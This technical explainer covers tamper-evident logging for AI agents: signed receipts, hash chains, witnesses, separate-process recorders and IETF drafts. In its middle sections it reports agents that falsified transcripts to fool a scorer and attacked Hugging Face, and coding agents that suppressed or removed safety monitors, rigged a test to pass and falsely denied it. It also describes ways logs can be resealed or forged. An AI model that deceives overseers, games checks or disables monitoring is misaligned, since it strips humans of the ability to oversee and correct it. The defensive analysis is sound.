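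Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six kinds of error average only 87%, even though the test used equal numbers of each kind. Basu also notes that errors models make unprompted may be subtler than planted ones, so it is unclear how well either figure would carry over to real use.

Each receipt carries an HMAC, a code that resembles a signature but is created and checked with the same secret key. Anyone who can check a receipt can therefore forge one, so the code is unsuitable for convincing an outsider. Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the code, but the published formula leaves out both that number and the extracted facts.

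This gap does little harm if the model can only emit text. An invented tool call fails the check because the runtime's store has no receipt for it, and the model cannot add one. The check would work almost as well without the HMAC, for much the same reason that Nguyen and Husain left their checks unsigned. The HMAC would help if something could edit the stored receipts but could not read the key.

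NabaOS would not help the shop find a second refund caused by a silent retry, because the runtime creates one receipt per tool call. The checking program would mark the model's claim of one refund as verified. Basu acknowledges that a receipt can be valid even if the tool returned false data, and that an attacker who steals the key can forge receipts. The runtime also can't produce receipts for steps it doesn't control, such as those inside some autonomous web agents. For these steps, NabaOS falls back on checks such as fetching each cited web page again, which caught 78.4% of invented sources.

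### What an inside recorder can explain

An in-process log is often the best way to find out why an agent did something. AgentTrace can store the prompts sent to the model, its replies and any reasoning it returned. For the shop, these records could show whether the model asked for one refund or two, and whether it had just read a suspicious message. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such logs lead to the right explanation. Still, the details help a developer who is looking for an honest mistake and has no reason to falsify the log.

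A recorder outside the agent's process can also collect this material. The provider processes the prompts and reasoning too, and *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google sign blocks of reasoning, or data attached to them, on their own servers. AlSayyad and colleagues note that AgentSight, which works from outside the agent's code, can link prompts to what the computer then does. The harness's own decisions are harder to observe from outside, including which approval check ran, what amount the harness held before it encrypted the request, and whether it shortened the result before returning it to the model.

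The shop has to turn on recording for some of this detail in advance. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommend recording the name of the model and the amount of text it processed, but make recording the conversation opt-in. A shop that kept those defaults and later investigated the second refund could find the length of the customer's message in its log, but not the message.

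## Have AI agents falsified their records or switched off monitoring?

An agent with a shell and the harness's permissions could alter its own log. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did falsify entries in their transcripts, on a small scale, during an internal test of their hacking skills. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two other agents had weakened its monitoring during routine coding work, and that one of them had denied doing so.

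### Why the agents wanted a false transcript

The July test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent broke in. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without open internet access. Many of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared server, and some went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

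Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

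Most of the trouble began with tasks that seemed impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to obtain the flag without using the vulnerability. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. An agent that hadn't used the vulnerability therefore had a reason to produce a transcript showing that it had.

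The agents were wrong about this. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed just by submitting the flag.

### What they changed

Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts. At least 96 of them, or roughly 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command or output differed from the real one. All the falsified calls they found were small tests of whether the falsification method worked. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

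Interest in tampering went beyond these tests. At least 20% of the agents expressed it clearly in their reasoning, the text a model produces for itself before it acts. One agent that coordinated much of the work on the board devoted more than 15% of its assignments to altering transcripts. At least a dozen agents helped develop the methods, and nearly a hundred copied them. Some agents crashed their own runs because of early mistakes.

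In every case the investigators saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but only rarely and weakly about hiding anything from people. In one of the strongest examples, an agent submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a bland, misleading description. No agent tried to alert a human to what the others were doing, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it.

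These conclusions about motive rest on what the agents wrote in their reasoning. The agents showed little interest in disguising it, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. An agent's written plan to deceive a scorer is therefore fairly strong evidence, for the same reason that the admission of a second refund in a log is. The lack of written plans to deceive people is weaker evidence. It may also be because these agents expected a program to judge them and had little reason to think about human readers.

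### Old entries and new ones

The falsified calls were all new entries. The agents had gained control of a component that relayed commands and outputs to the transcript, so from then on the transcript could show one command while another ran. They had to set this up with ordinary tool calls, which the transcript recorded.

Some agents also aimed to alter earlier log entries. An agent that had already seen the flag reasoned that the scorer would find the earlier entry and disqualify the agent, however convincing the later entries looked. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent successfully editing or deleting such an entry, but they could not rule it out. Agents could change log files inside their own containers, but they correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative copy.

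| Part of the record | What agents tried | What Wijk and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| New tool calls and outputs | Make the transcript show something else | Success in at least 96 transcripts, all small tests |
| Earlier entries in the stored transcript | Edit or delete them | No success found, but not ruled out |
| Log files in the agent's own container | Edit or delete them | Possible, but not the authoritative copy |
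| Messages on the shared board | Edit or delete them | No success found, but not ruled out |
| The agent's own reasoning | Very little | No apparent interest in manipulating it |

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI stored the transcripts where the agents could not write to them, but new entries came through something the agents could write to. In terms of the five questions about independence, this would mean that the storage was separate from the agents but the observation was not. Better protection for the stored transcript would not have prevented the 96 cases, just as the hash chain in the aider experiment did not reveal entries that were false when written. An investigator who can find the point where an agent began its preparations has good reason to trust the earlier entries more than the later ones.

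Restarts of an agent's container could also wipe the record of its recent activity, and some agents deliberately tried to cause such a loss. The investigators saw no sign that this had worked by 13 July, the end of the period they had agreed to study. OpenAI says agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July, but the investigators did not examine that week.

### The investigators' own evidence

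Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they depended on OpenAI for almost everything they read. OpenAI supplied more data on several occasions when they asked, but they had no direct access to its infrastructure and could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

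Most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board. The 7% figure therefore applies to those agents, which had access to shared tampering tools, not to all the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched in the test.

To find out how much was missing from the transcripts, the investigators picked 100 board messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimate that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and an unknown share appeared to stop early.

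The board is an imperfect check, because the agents wrote its contents and by 13 July had administrator credentials for the server that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents materially altered the copy the investigators received. After some agents impersonated others on the board, the agents devised a scheme for signing their messages cryptographically.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing budget. The investigators estimated them instead, so the order of events across different agents is approximate.

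The most awkward problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, did much of the analysis. Three people could not read over a thousand transcripts in six days, as many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have. Using GPT-5.6 Sol would lower the score on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, which marks down an audit that shares components with the audited system.

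This matters less for the falsified calls the analysis found, because a person can check each one against the surrounding text. It matters more for the claim that no subtler falsifications exist, which depends on the search having been good enough to find them. All the known cases were obvious, and Dai and colleagues' experiment with altered records suggests that careful changes are much harder to spot, so the count of 96 is best read as a minimum.

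OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the public report by Wijk and colleagues, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so they paraphrased others. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

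They stand by their conclusions, and the main ones are unfavorable to OpenAI. If these terms biased the report, they probably made the findings milder, so they give little reason to doubt that the 96 altered transcripts exist.

### Did the falsified entries reach OpenAI's graders?

In its own technical report, published the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but said that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues, however, found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given them.

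Both statements could be true. The graders and monitors may read a copy of the record taken before it reaches the component that the agents controlled. OpenAI's sentence may refer mainly to other runs, since it appears in a discussion of both training and evaluation. Or OpenAI may not count a small test as having affected a log. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their agreed scope, so their findings cannot show which explanation is right. OpenAI could settle the question by stating which component produces the graders' copy and comparing that copy with the 96 transcripts.

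Even if OpenAI's statement is correct, it offers limited reassurance about July. The grader in this test did not check how an agent had obtained the flag. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these evaluations. The people who investigated afterwards did need accurate transcripts, and some of their copies contained false entries.

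OpenAI reports that its current monitors, had they been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, after the fact, on an incident it already understood. The claim is still plausible because the agents described their plans openly in their reasoning. That openness also suggests that the reasoning was a more reliable record of this incident than the tool outputs were.

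### Two coding agents in October 2026

Unlike the July agents, which were trying to cheat a test, the two agents that OpenAI described on 20 October were doing ordinary engineering work inside the company. Both weakened a system that monitors agents for behaviour that conflicts with people's intentions.

The first case in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* is dated 3 October. A researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback in Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post anything there while searching. When the monitor attached to this work stalled, the agent considered whether the rule also covered automatic safety alerts and decided it did not. A subagent, to which it had delegated part of the job, agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The first agent then reversed its decision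 and ordered the subagent to suppress them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor, but when it passed the job to a subagent, it weakened the instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate" to the reference code. The agent and subagent then took that wording as permission to drop the monitor, and the finished program had none. They had also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence, so the program would have passed a routine test run without a monitor. The agent told the user that the work was done, and when the user asked directly whether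 it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

In the first case, the record survived and was still readable, but nobody knew there was a reason to read it. In the second, the monitor would never have recorded the new program, and the user received only a false account of the change. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring switched off, although the agent itself was still monitored.

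OpenAI has not settled on an explanation. It said both agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, in which case the agents were too determined to finish the job and were not trying to escape oversight. OpenAI is also investigating whether the agents tend to evade monitoring in particular. It plans to compare the models' behaviour in paired tests, rerun the agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine the models' internal activity.

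The details fit the benign reading reasonably well. Neither agent had an obvious use for being unmonitored, and each could point to an instruction that seemed to justify its choice. But ignorance alone seems unlikely to explain what they did, because the first agent had initially interpreted its instruction correctly and the second had been explicitly told to keep the monitor. The false denial is also ambiguous, since the agent may have lost track of what its subagent had done or may have given an answer it had reason to know was wrong.

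The agent's motive matters for predicting the next gap in the record, but not for finding out what the unmonitored program did, because that record is missing whatever the motive was. A test with ambiguous instructions would show how often agents misread them but, like the shop's test refunds, it would be less informative about a model that was trying to evade monitoring.

OpenAI did not give either incident its highest severity rating, and no automatic system stopped either run. The company already required a second model to review its internal coding agents' actions and expected that reviewer to block attempts to get around security measures. OpenAI has since given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring and plans to automatically terminate any workload that does not meet its monitoring requirements.

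### How far this carries over to ordinary agents

Several conditions in July were unusual. The model that drove the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The agents worked without the safeguards that customers' agents have, often on tasks nobody had solved, and some had budgets large enough to keep going for days. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions could reduce the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That result is preliminary, and it does not measure how often agents falsify records.

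It may also have little bearing on cases like those in October, because both of those agents weakened the monitoring by editing code and settings that their work allowed them to change, without having to break into anything.

Nobody has published a rate for ordinary use. The October disclosure covers two incidents and "several" similar cases, but doesn't give the number of coding jobs that OpenAI's agents completed in the same period. Two incidents in a thousand jobs would be alarming, while two in ten million might be less frequent than the same mistake by human programmers. The incidents come from one company, which looked for them and chose to publish them, so the lack of similar reports from other operators may only mean that they have not looked.

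An operator can learn more from its own agents' permissions than from these counts. A support agent with only a refund tool could not remove a monitor, but a coding agent that maintains the shop's software, including the code that logs refunds, could do what the October agents did during a routine update.

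## What do signatures, hash chains and public logs prove?

The July agents put false tool calls into their transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent changing an older entry. Cryptography can give any log similar protection by making later changes visible. Engineers build this protection in layers, each of which exposes a change that the layers below it would not.

### What a signature covers

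Suppose the shop rents its agent from a vendor, and the vendor's recorder signs a receipt for every refund. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the exact bytes of a receipt.

Two programs may write the same data as different bytes, with different spacing or a different order of fields. In *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, Sahu (2026) therefore fixes the order of the fields and advises writing amounts as whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents, because programs can format fractions differently and then reject valid signatures.

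A valid signature shows which key was used to sign, but not who owns it. In Sahu's format, every receipt includes the public key for checking it. A forger could therefore create a new key pair, sign false receipts with the private key and include the public one, and every signature would pass. To detect this, the reader has to compare the included key with one obtained separately from the vendor.

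Signing each receipt separately does not show whether any receipts are missing. If the vendor deletes the receipt for the second refund, the signatures on the remaining receipts are still valid.

### Linking the entries

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || r_i)

The entry is r_i, its fingerprint is h_i, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the recorder uses an agreed starting value, such as zero.

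A toy hash function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the refund in dollars, and keeps the last two digits. The log below holds four refunds, and the second is the unwanted one. The first fingerprint is 7 × 0 + 40 = 40. For the second, 7 × 40 + 40 = 320, so the fingerprint is 20.

| Entry | Refund | Original fingerprint | Correct fingerprint if entry 2 becomes $4 | Fingerprint after deleting entry 2 and recalculating |
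|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | $40 | 20 | 84 | (deleted) |
| 3 | $15 | 55 | 03 | 95 |
| 4 | $25 | 10 | 46 | 90 |

If an employee changes entry 2 to $4, its fingerprint should be 84, but the log still lists 20. Any reader who repeats the calculation will find the mismatch. Correcting the 20 to 84 only moves the mismatch to entry 3. The employee could look for another amount that gives the same two digits under this toy function, such as $140, but finding a match is infeasible with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

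However, anyone who holds the whole log can alter it and then recalculate every later fingerprint, which is called resealing. In the last column, the log's keeper has deleted the second refund and resealed the chain. Every link is now correct, and nothing in the file shows that there was once a fourth entry. If the recorder also signs each entry, people without the key cannot reseal the chain, but the vendor has the key.

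Removing the newest entries is even easier, because no earlier fingerprint depends on them. Sahu acknowledges that the remaining receipts would not reveal the removal. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which an agent's signed and chained log lists three emails and passes every check, while the mail gateway's log lists four.

Detecting a resealed log requires a fingerprint stored where the log's keeper cannot change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, supplies its latest fingerprint on request, and operators can put that fingerprint in a public log or in storage that blocks edits. The chain in *aiAuthZ* covers fingerprints of the data, not the data itself, so an operator can later erase customers' details without breaking the chain.

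Small design errors can weaken a hash chain. Msebenzi (2026), in *The evidence.\* Family*, warns against joining fields without marking where each one ends. Without those marks, version "x/0" with session "123" gives the same text as version "x/01" with session "23", so someone could splice records from one session into another. A chain also needs a single writer, because two programs that append at the same moment would both link to the same earlier entry.

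### Erasing old keys

An intruder who steals the key to a signed chain can alter old entries as well as forge new ones. Forward-secure logging protects the entries written before the theft. Bellare and Yee proposed the idea in 1997, and in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), Schneier and Kelsey developed a version for machines that might be broken into.

The recorder starts with a secret key, K_1, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. The recorder uses K_1 to compute a code for the first entry, much like the HMAC on NabaOS receipts. It then computes K_2 = H(K_1), where H is a hash function, erases K_1, and uses K_2 for the second entry, and so on. Nobody can feasibly reverse H, so K_2 does not reveal K_1. The trusted machine can compute every key from its copy of K_1 and check the whole log.

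Suppose a hijacked agent breaks into the recorder after the third refund. It finds only K_4, which lets it write whatever it likes from the fourth entry onwards. It cannot change the second entry, or delete it and move the third into its place, because either step requires K_2. It could delete everything after the first entry, but without K_2 it could not add replacements. The log would stop there, which would look suspicious to anyone who knew that the agent had kept working.

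This protection depends on erasing every copy of the old keys, but a backup may contain one, and a vendor that sets up the recorder could keep K_1. Forward-secure logging therefore helps a vendor against intruders much more than it helps a shop that distrusts the vendor.

### Merkle trees and witnesses

To check that an entry belongs to a hash chain, a reader has to work through the links between that entry and a fingerprint the reader trusts. A Merkle tree shortens this work by combining hashes in pairs. For a log of four refunds, the log's keeper hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d, then computes ab = H(a || b) and cd = H(c || d). Hashing those two together gives the root, H(ab || cd), which is a single fingerprint of the whole log.

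An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For the second refund, the keeper sends the shop the entry with a and cd. The shop hashes the entry to get b, computes ab and then the root, and compares that root with the one the keeper signed. The proof contains two hashes for a log of four entries and one more each time the log doubles, so a log of a million entries needs about 20. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal to apply such logs to agents' actions, cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which 3 KB of proof was enough for a log of 80 million events.

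A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose the shop saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has six. The new root is H(old root || ef), where ef is the combined hash of the two new entries. The keeper sends ef, and the shop checks that hashing the saved root with ef gives the new root. If the keeper had deleted the second refund, it could not find a value of ef that passed this check. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the check works the same way.

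Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity, relies on these consistency proofs. They don't guarantee that a log has not forked, meaning split into two histories, although *Right to History* claims they do. A vendor could show the investigator a log with both refunds and show the shop another log with only one. As long as it only added entries to each log, it could give both readers valid consistency proofs. The readers can detect the fork by comparing roots, because two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the vendor, prove that it kept two histories.

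Readers may never make that comparison, so a witness can do it for them. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) describes a version in which the log stays private and only a small signed checkpoint leaves the vendor. The checkpoint contains the number of entries and a fingerprint of the whole log, along with the same two values from the previous checkpoint. The witness compares those earlier values with the last checkpoint it accepted, checks the consistency proof, and countersigns. If a check fails, the witness must refuse to countersign and treat the failure as evidence of tampering. Software for witnessing public logs already exists; for example, *siglog 0.1.0* (Docs.rs) documents a small log server that includes a witness.

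The vendor could still show each history to a different witness, so Mih advises readers to consult more than one when they fear collusion. For example, if there are five witnesses and every reader requires countersignatures from three, any two readers share at least one witness. That witness would have to countersign both histories, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

Mih describes several gaps in witnessing. The witness never receives the entries, so it cannot supply a missing one. Entries written since the last witnessed checkpoint have no outside protection. The vendor might keep a second log under another name. A witness run by the vendor counts only as a copy.

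### When did the recorder write the entry?

The time in an entry normally comes from the recorder's own clock, which the vendor controls. A hash chain fixes the order in which the recorder wrote its entries, but not when it wrote them. An outside timestamp authority can take a fingerprint of the data, add the current time and sign both. The signature shows that the data existed by that time, but the data may describe something that happened much earlier or never happened.

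Witnessed checkpoints set a similar limit. According to Mih, a vendor can backdate an entry by at most the checkpoint interval plus the witness's delay, which comes to 61 minutes with hourly checkpoints and a one-minute delay.

In the earlier example, the agent sent a refund at 10:02 and a manager approved it at 10:05. If the next checkpoint was at 11:00, the vendor could have written both entries at 10:30, in either order and with any times. To prove that the approval came first, the vendor would need an outside timestamp on the approval earlier than the payments company's time for the refund.

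Some timestamps also have legal effect. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions against signed permissions, plans to have a provider qualified under the EU's eIDAS regulation seal and timestamp its checkpoints. The law would then presume the checkpoints were intact, so anyone who disputed this would have to show otherwise.

### Making gaps visible

None of these methods reveals a refund that the recorder never wrote down. Zhao and colleagues proved that an agent's own log cannot rule out omitted actions, even when the log has signatures, a hash chain and outside checkpoints. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system that stores its checkpoints on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can only be true of the entries its log received.

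Developers can still design a recorder so that some omissions leave a visible gap, most simply by numbering the entries. If the shop receives entries 1, 2 and 4, entry 3 went missing after the recorder numbered it, but a refund that never received a number leaves no gap. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) requires software that checks a log to reject it if it skips a number or doesn't start from the beginning, and to report duplicates. An identical copy may be harmless, but two different entries with the same number mean that the signer has produced two histories.

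A heartbeat is an entry that the recorder writes at regular intervals, even when nothing has happened. Suppose it should write one every minute, but the log has none between 10:01 and 10:09. Either the recorder was down or someone deleted its entries, and the shop knows which eight minutes to ask the payments company about. Mih gets a similar effect by making vendors declare the longest interval between checkpoints, so that a late checkpoint is a warning. But a steady heartbeat shows only that the recorder is running, and it will continue even if someone has removed the wrapper around the refund tool.

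The recorder can also write the intention before each action and the outcome after it. If the harness crashes in the middle of a refund, the log will contain an intention with no outcome, and an investigator will know which refund to look up. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines separate entries for a tool call and its result, which would suit this approach. For it to work, the harness must not send the refund until the intention is safely stored, ideally in a place where the harness cannot delete anything.

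A log should record failures as well as successes. Msebenzi distinguishes completed actions, actions that a check blocked, actions that a person or policy refused, errors, and timeouts. Recorders must keep all of these, because a log of only successes cannot show that a check ever stopped anything. If the recorder fails, Msebenzi lets the operator decide whether the agent may continue, but forbids hiding the failure.

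None of these measures detects the silent retry. The recorder writes one intention and one outcome, with consecutive numbers and regular heartbeats, while the payments company makes two refunds.

### The case of halo-record

Halo-record, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, shows how much a chain depends on an outside witness. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a recorder that runs inside the agent and adds one chained line to a file for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. Kuan intends it for vendors whose customers ask what an agent did with their data. According to the project's Python package page, PyPI's *halo-record*, checking the chain requires no secret, so customers can do it without the vendor's help.

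But rebuilding the chain doesn't require a secret either. The project's demonstration invites users to delete a line and see the report detect the change. This test is easy to pass because users leave the later fingerprints unchanged and the demonstration has already registered the chain with a witness. The project's page says that a vendor could delete a bad day and reseal the chain, yet it also claims that a chain held by the vendor alone proves that nobody edited or reordered the entries. When Kuan presented the project on Hacker News as brian_kuan, in *Show HN*, a reader asked why the holder couldn't edit the entries and reseal the chain too. The objection is correct, because without a witness the chain reveals edits only by people who cannot or do not reseal it.

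Halo-record's witness periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. For the toy log, it would store 4 and 10. The resealed log has three entries and ends in 90, so a customer who compares it with the stored values will discover the deletion. The witness can't reveal a refund that was never logged, because it counts only the entries in the log, although the project's page presents it as a solution to that problem too.

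It is unclear who should run the witness. The package lets vendors run one themselves, but according to PyPI, a vendor can prove completeness to a customer only with a witness the customer has reason to trust. Kuan hopes to fund the project by hosting a witness, which gives him an interest in persuading vendors that they need one. He agreed with a Hacker News commenter that the lack of a well-known host was a problem. He expects customers to demand regular checkpoints before they buy, and argues that they would notice if one didn't arrive.

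Another commenter suggested that vendors commit in advance to a list of what they will deliver, so that each customer can look for gaps. Kuan replied that customers could then detect a listed item that never arrives, but not an item that was never listed, and that security teams fear unlisted items most.

### The IETF drafts of 2026

Several engineers have written up designs like these as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A draft lapses after six months unless its author renews or replaces it, and the IETF warns against citing one as anything other than work in progress. The drafts by Sahu, Msebenzi, Toraman and Mih, and the one by Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, are all individual proposals, not standards. The first version of the Birkholz, Heldt and Steele draft expired on 29 August 2026. Sahu cites seven other drafts that define signed or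 chained records of agents' actions. There are more, such as Cardillo's *RER Run Artifact Format* (2026), which combines a chained log of a run with a signed statement of what the agent was allowed to do.

The proposals disagree mainly about how much to rely on outsiders. Sahu's receipts need no outside service, because some organisations work without network access and some auditors may not trust such a service. As a result, the format alone cannot reveal that the final receipts are missing. Mih sends witnesses only checkpoints, which keeps the entries private and the overhead low. Toraman's receipts can go into an outside log one by one. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele aim to assure readers that the recorded conversation is the one that took place. A signature cannot do this, so they also plan to use remote attestation as evidence of how the recorder worked.

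Toraman builds on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), the IETF's framework for transparency logs. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out the framework. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service, which checks it, adds it to a log and returns signed proof that it did so. The framework became a Proposed Standard in June 2026, but that approval does not cover the agent drafts that use it.

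Under Toraman's rules, the service must check the signature on the agent's receipt as well as the one on the envelope around it. Otherwise a trusted customer of the service could register a forged receipt. If the service cannot obtain the key to check the receipt's signature, it must refuse to register the receipt. Toraman reports that the existing software doesn't yet produce everything that registration requires, and that nobody has published a demonstration with an outside service. The part of the design that would provide an independent log is therefore untested.

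### What a valid receipt does not claim

According to Toraman, a receipt does not show that the agent was correct, safe or wise, or that the recorded inputs were true or complete. Nor does it show that a named person approved this exact action beforehand, that the receiving system carried out the request, or that anything changed in the physical world. A receipt marked "executed" means only that the agent's side sent the request or tried to. The shop could not tell from such a receipt whether the payments company had paid.

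Toraman also limits what a checker may conclude from a problem with the evidence. Suppose the vendor's log ends at entry 3, and someone gives the shop a checkpoint for a fourth entry, but the shop cannot authenticate the checkpoint. The shop may report that the checkpoint is unusable, but not that the vendor deleted an entry. Otherwise anyone could accuse the vendor with a made-up file. Even an authentic checkpoint would prove only that the log and the checkpoint disagree, since a signing error could also explain the mismatch.

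Signatures, hash chains and witnesses cannot make a false first entry true. The aider experiment showed this for hash chains, and an honest witness would countersign the same false log, producing what Mih calls "a perfectly witnessed set of false records". The vendor can no longer replace the false entry with a more convincing one once the payments company's list of refunds turns up, but somebody has to obtain that list. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one, so an auditor who received only that record would have nothing to compare it with.

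## What is gained by recording from a separate process?

An operator can give an auditor a second account of the agent's actions by putting a recorder outside the harness's process. Three designs are common, and all can run on the agent's own machine. A signing daemon is a background program that receives reports of actions and signs them. A proxy relays traffic between the agent and the services it uses. A kernel sensor records what programs ask the operating system to do. All three keep the record out of the harness's memory, but they get their information in very different ways.

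### A daemon that signs whatever it receives

Agent Receipts (2026) provides quick-start code that signs receipts inside the agent's process, but warns developers not to use that setup in production. It recommends using a daemon instead, as described in *agent-receipts-daemon* (Agent Receipts, 2026). The harness sends the daemon a message through a socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. The message contains the tool's name, its input and output, any error, and a decision (allowed, denied or pending). The daemon replaces the input and output with hashes, adds a sequence number, the previous receipt's hash and the time of arrival, and signs the result. It also identifies the sending process through the operating system and includes that process's number, user account and program file.

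Recording from a separate process keeps the agent's shell from copying the key, which it has no permission to read, or editing the stored receipts, which belong to another user account. The daemon is also the log's only writer, which prevents the losses that occur when several programs write to one log at once.

The protection depends on giving the daemon its own user account. By default, the daemon keeps its key in its user's home folder, in a file that only that user can read. If the operator starts the daemon under the agent's account, the agent's shell can also read the file.

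Even a well-protected daemon does not ensure that an entry is true. If the harness sends two refunds and reports one, the daemon signs one receipt. If a hijacked agent uses its shell to report that a refund was denied, the daemon can sign that too. A component that signs whatever it receives, without having observed the action, is a signing oracle. An attacker doesn't need to steal its key, because it will sign false statements on request. A daemon would have signed every falsehood in the aider experiment. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) states that whoever controls the agent's runtime can produce false records that pass every signature check.

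The daemon directly observes who sent a report and when. If a script in the shell sends a false report, the receipt will contain the script's process number instead of the harness's, and an investigator who checks may notice. But if the harness sends the false report, the sender's details will be correct.

The daemon can also miss actions. The harness sends its messages without waiting for a reply, so a refund goes ahead even if the daemon has crashed. The May 2026 version doesn't count lost messages, and its sequence numbers don't reveal them because the daemon numbers only the messages it receives.

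### Making the agent wait for the record

*CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a way to close that last gap. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run an outside program before each tool call. Zhou's program checks the call against the operator's policy and writes the decision to disk before it returns permission. If the write fails, the program blocks the call. The median delay was about 85 milliseconds. When Zhou launched 20 calls at once, all 20 ended up in a single hash chain.

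The program still depends on the harness to report each call and to obey a refusal. Its records show that a call was permitted, but not that it ran. They can also lose information before the program computes any hash. The part that translates Codex's commands joined each command's arguments with spaces, so a command to delete one file named "old refunds" could produce the same record as a command to delete two files, "old" and "refunds". Zhou also found that the software that checks receipts lacked five comparisons, so a validly signed receipt could contradict the log entry it referred to. Adding the comparisons fixed the receipt problem, but no later check can recover the lost boundaries between arguments.

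*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) makes a stronger claim for a similar design. A wrapper intercepts each tool call, hashes the input, forwards the call and hashes the output. A separate local service, the Verifier Stack, then signs a receipt. Gupta writes that the receipts contain "proof of what was actually executed" and that the agent cannot perform an undetected operation. Both claims depend on the wrapper, but Gupta does not specify whether it runs in the harness's process. If it does, the Verifier Stack is a signing oracle, meaning it signs whatever that process submits.

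Gupta ran 150 test episodes with small models that could search, run code and edit files. Other small models and rule-based programs, called Audit Agents, read the receipts and looked for forbidden actions. They took 11.9 seconds on average to detect one, compared with 21.8 seconds for ordinary log monitoring. That is a reduction of 45%, although the paper's text gives 12.4%. Other figures disagree too:

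| Measure | Paper's text | Paper's results table |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop a detected violation | About 6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| False alarms | Under 7% | 9% |

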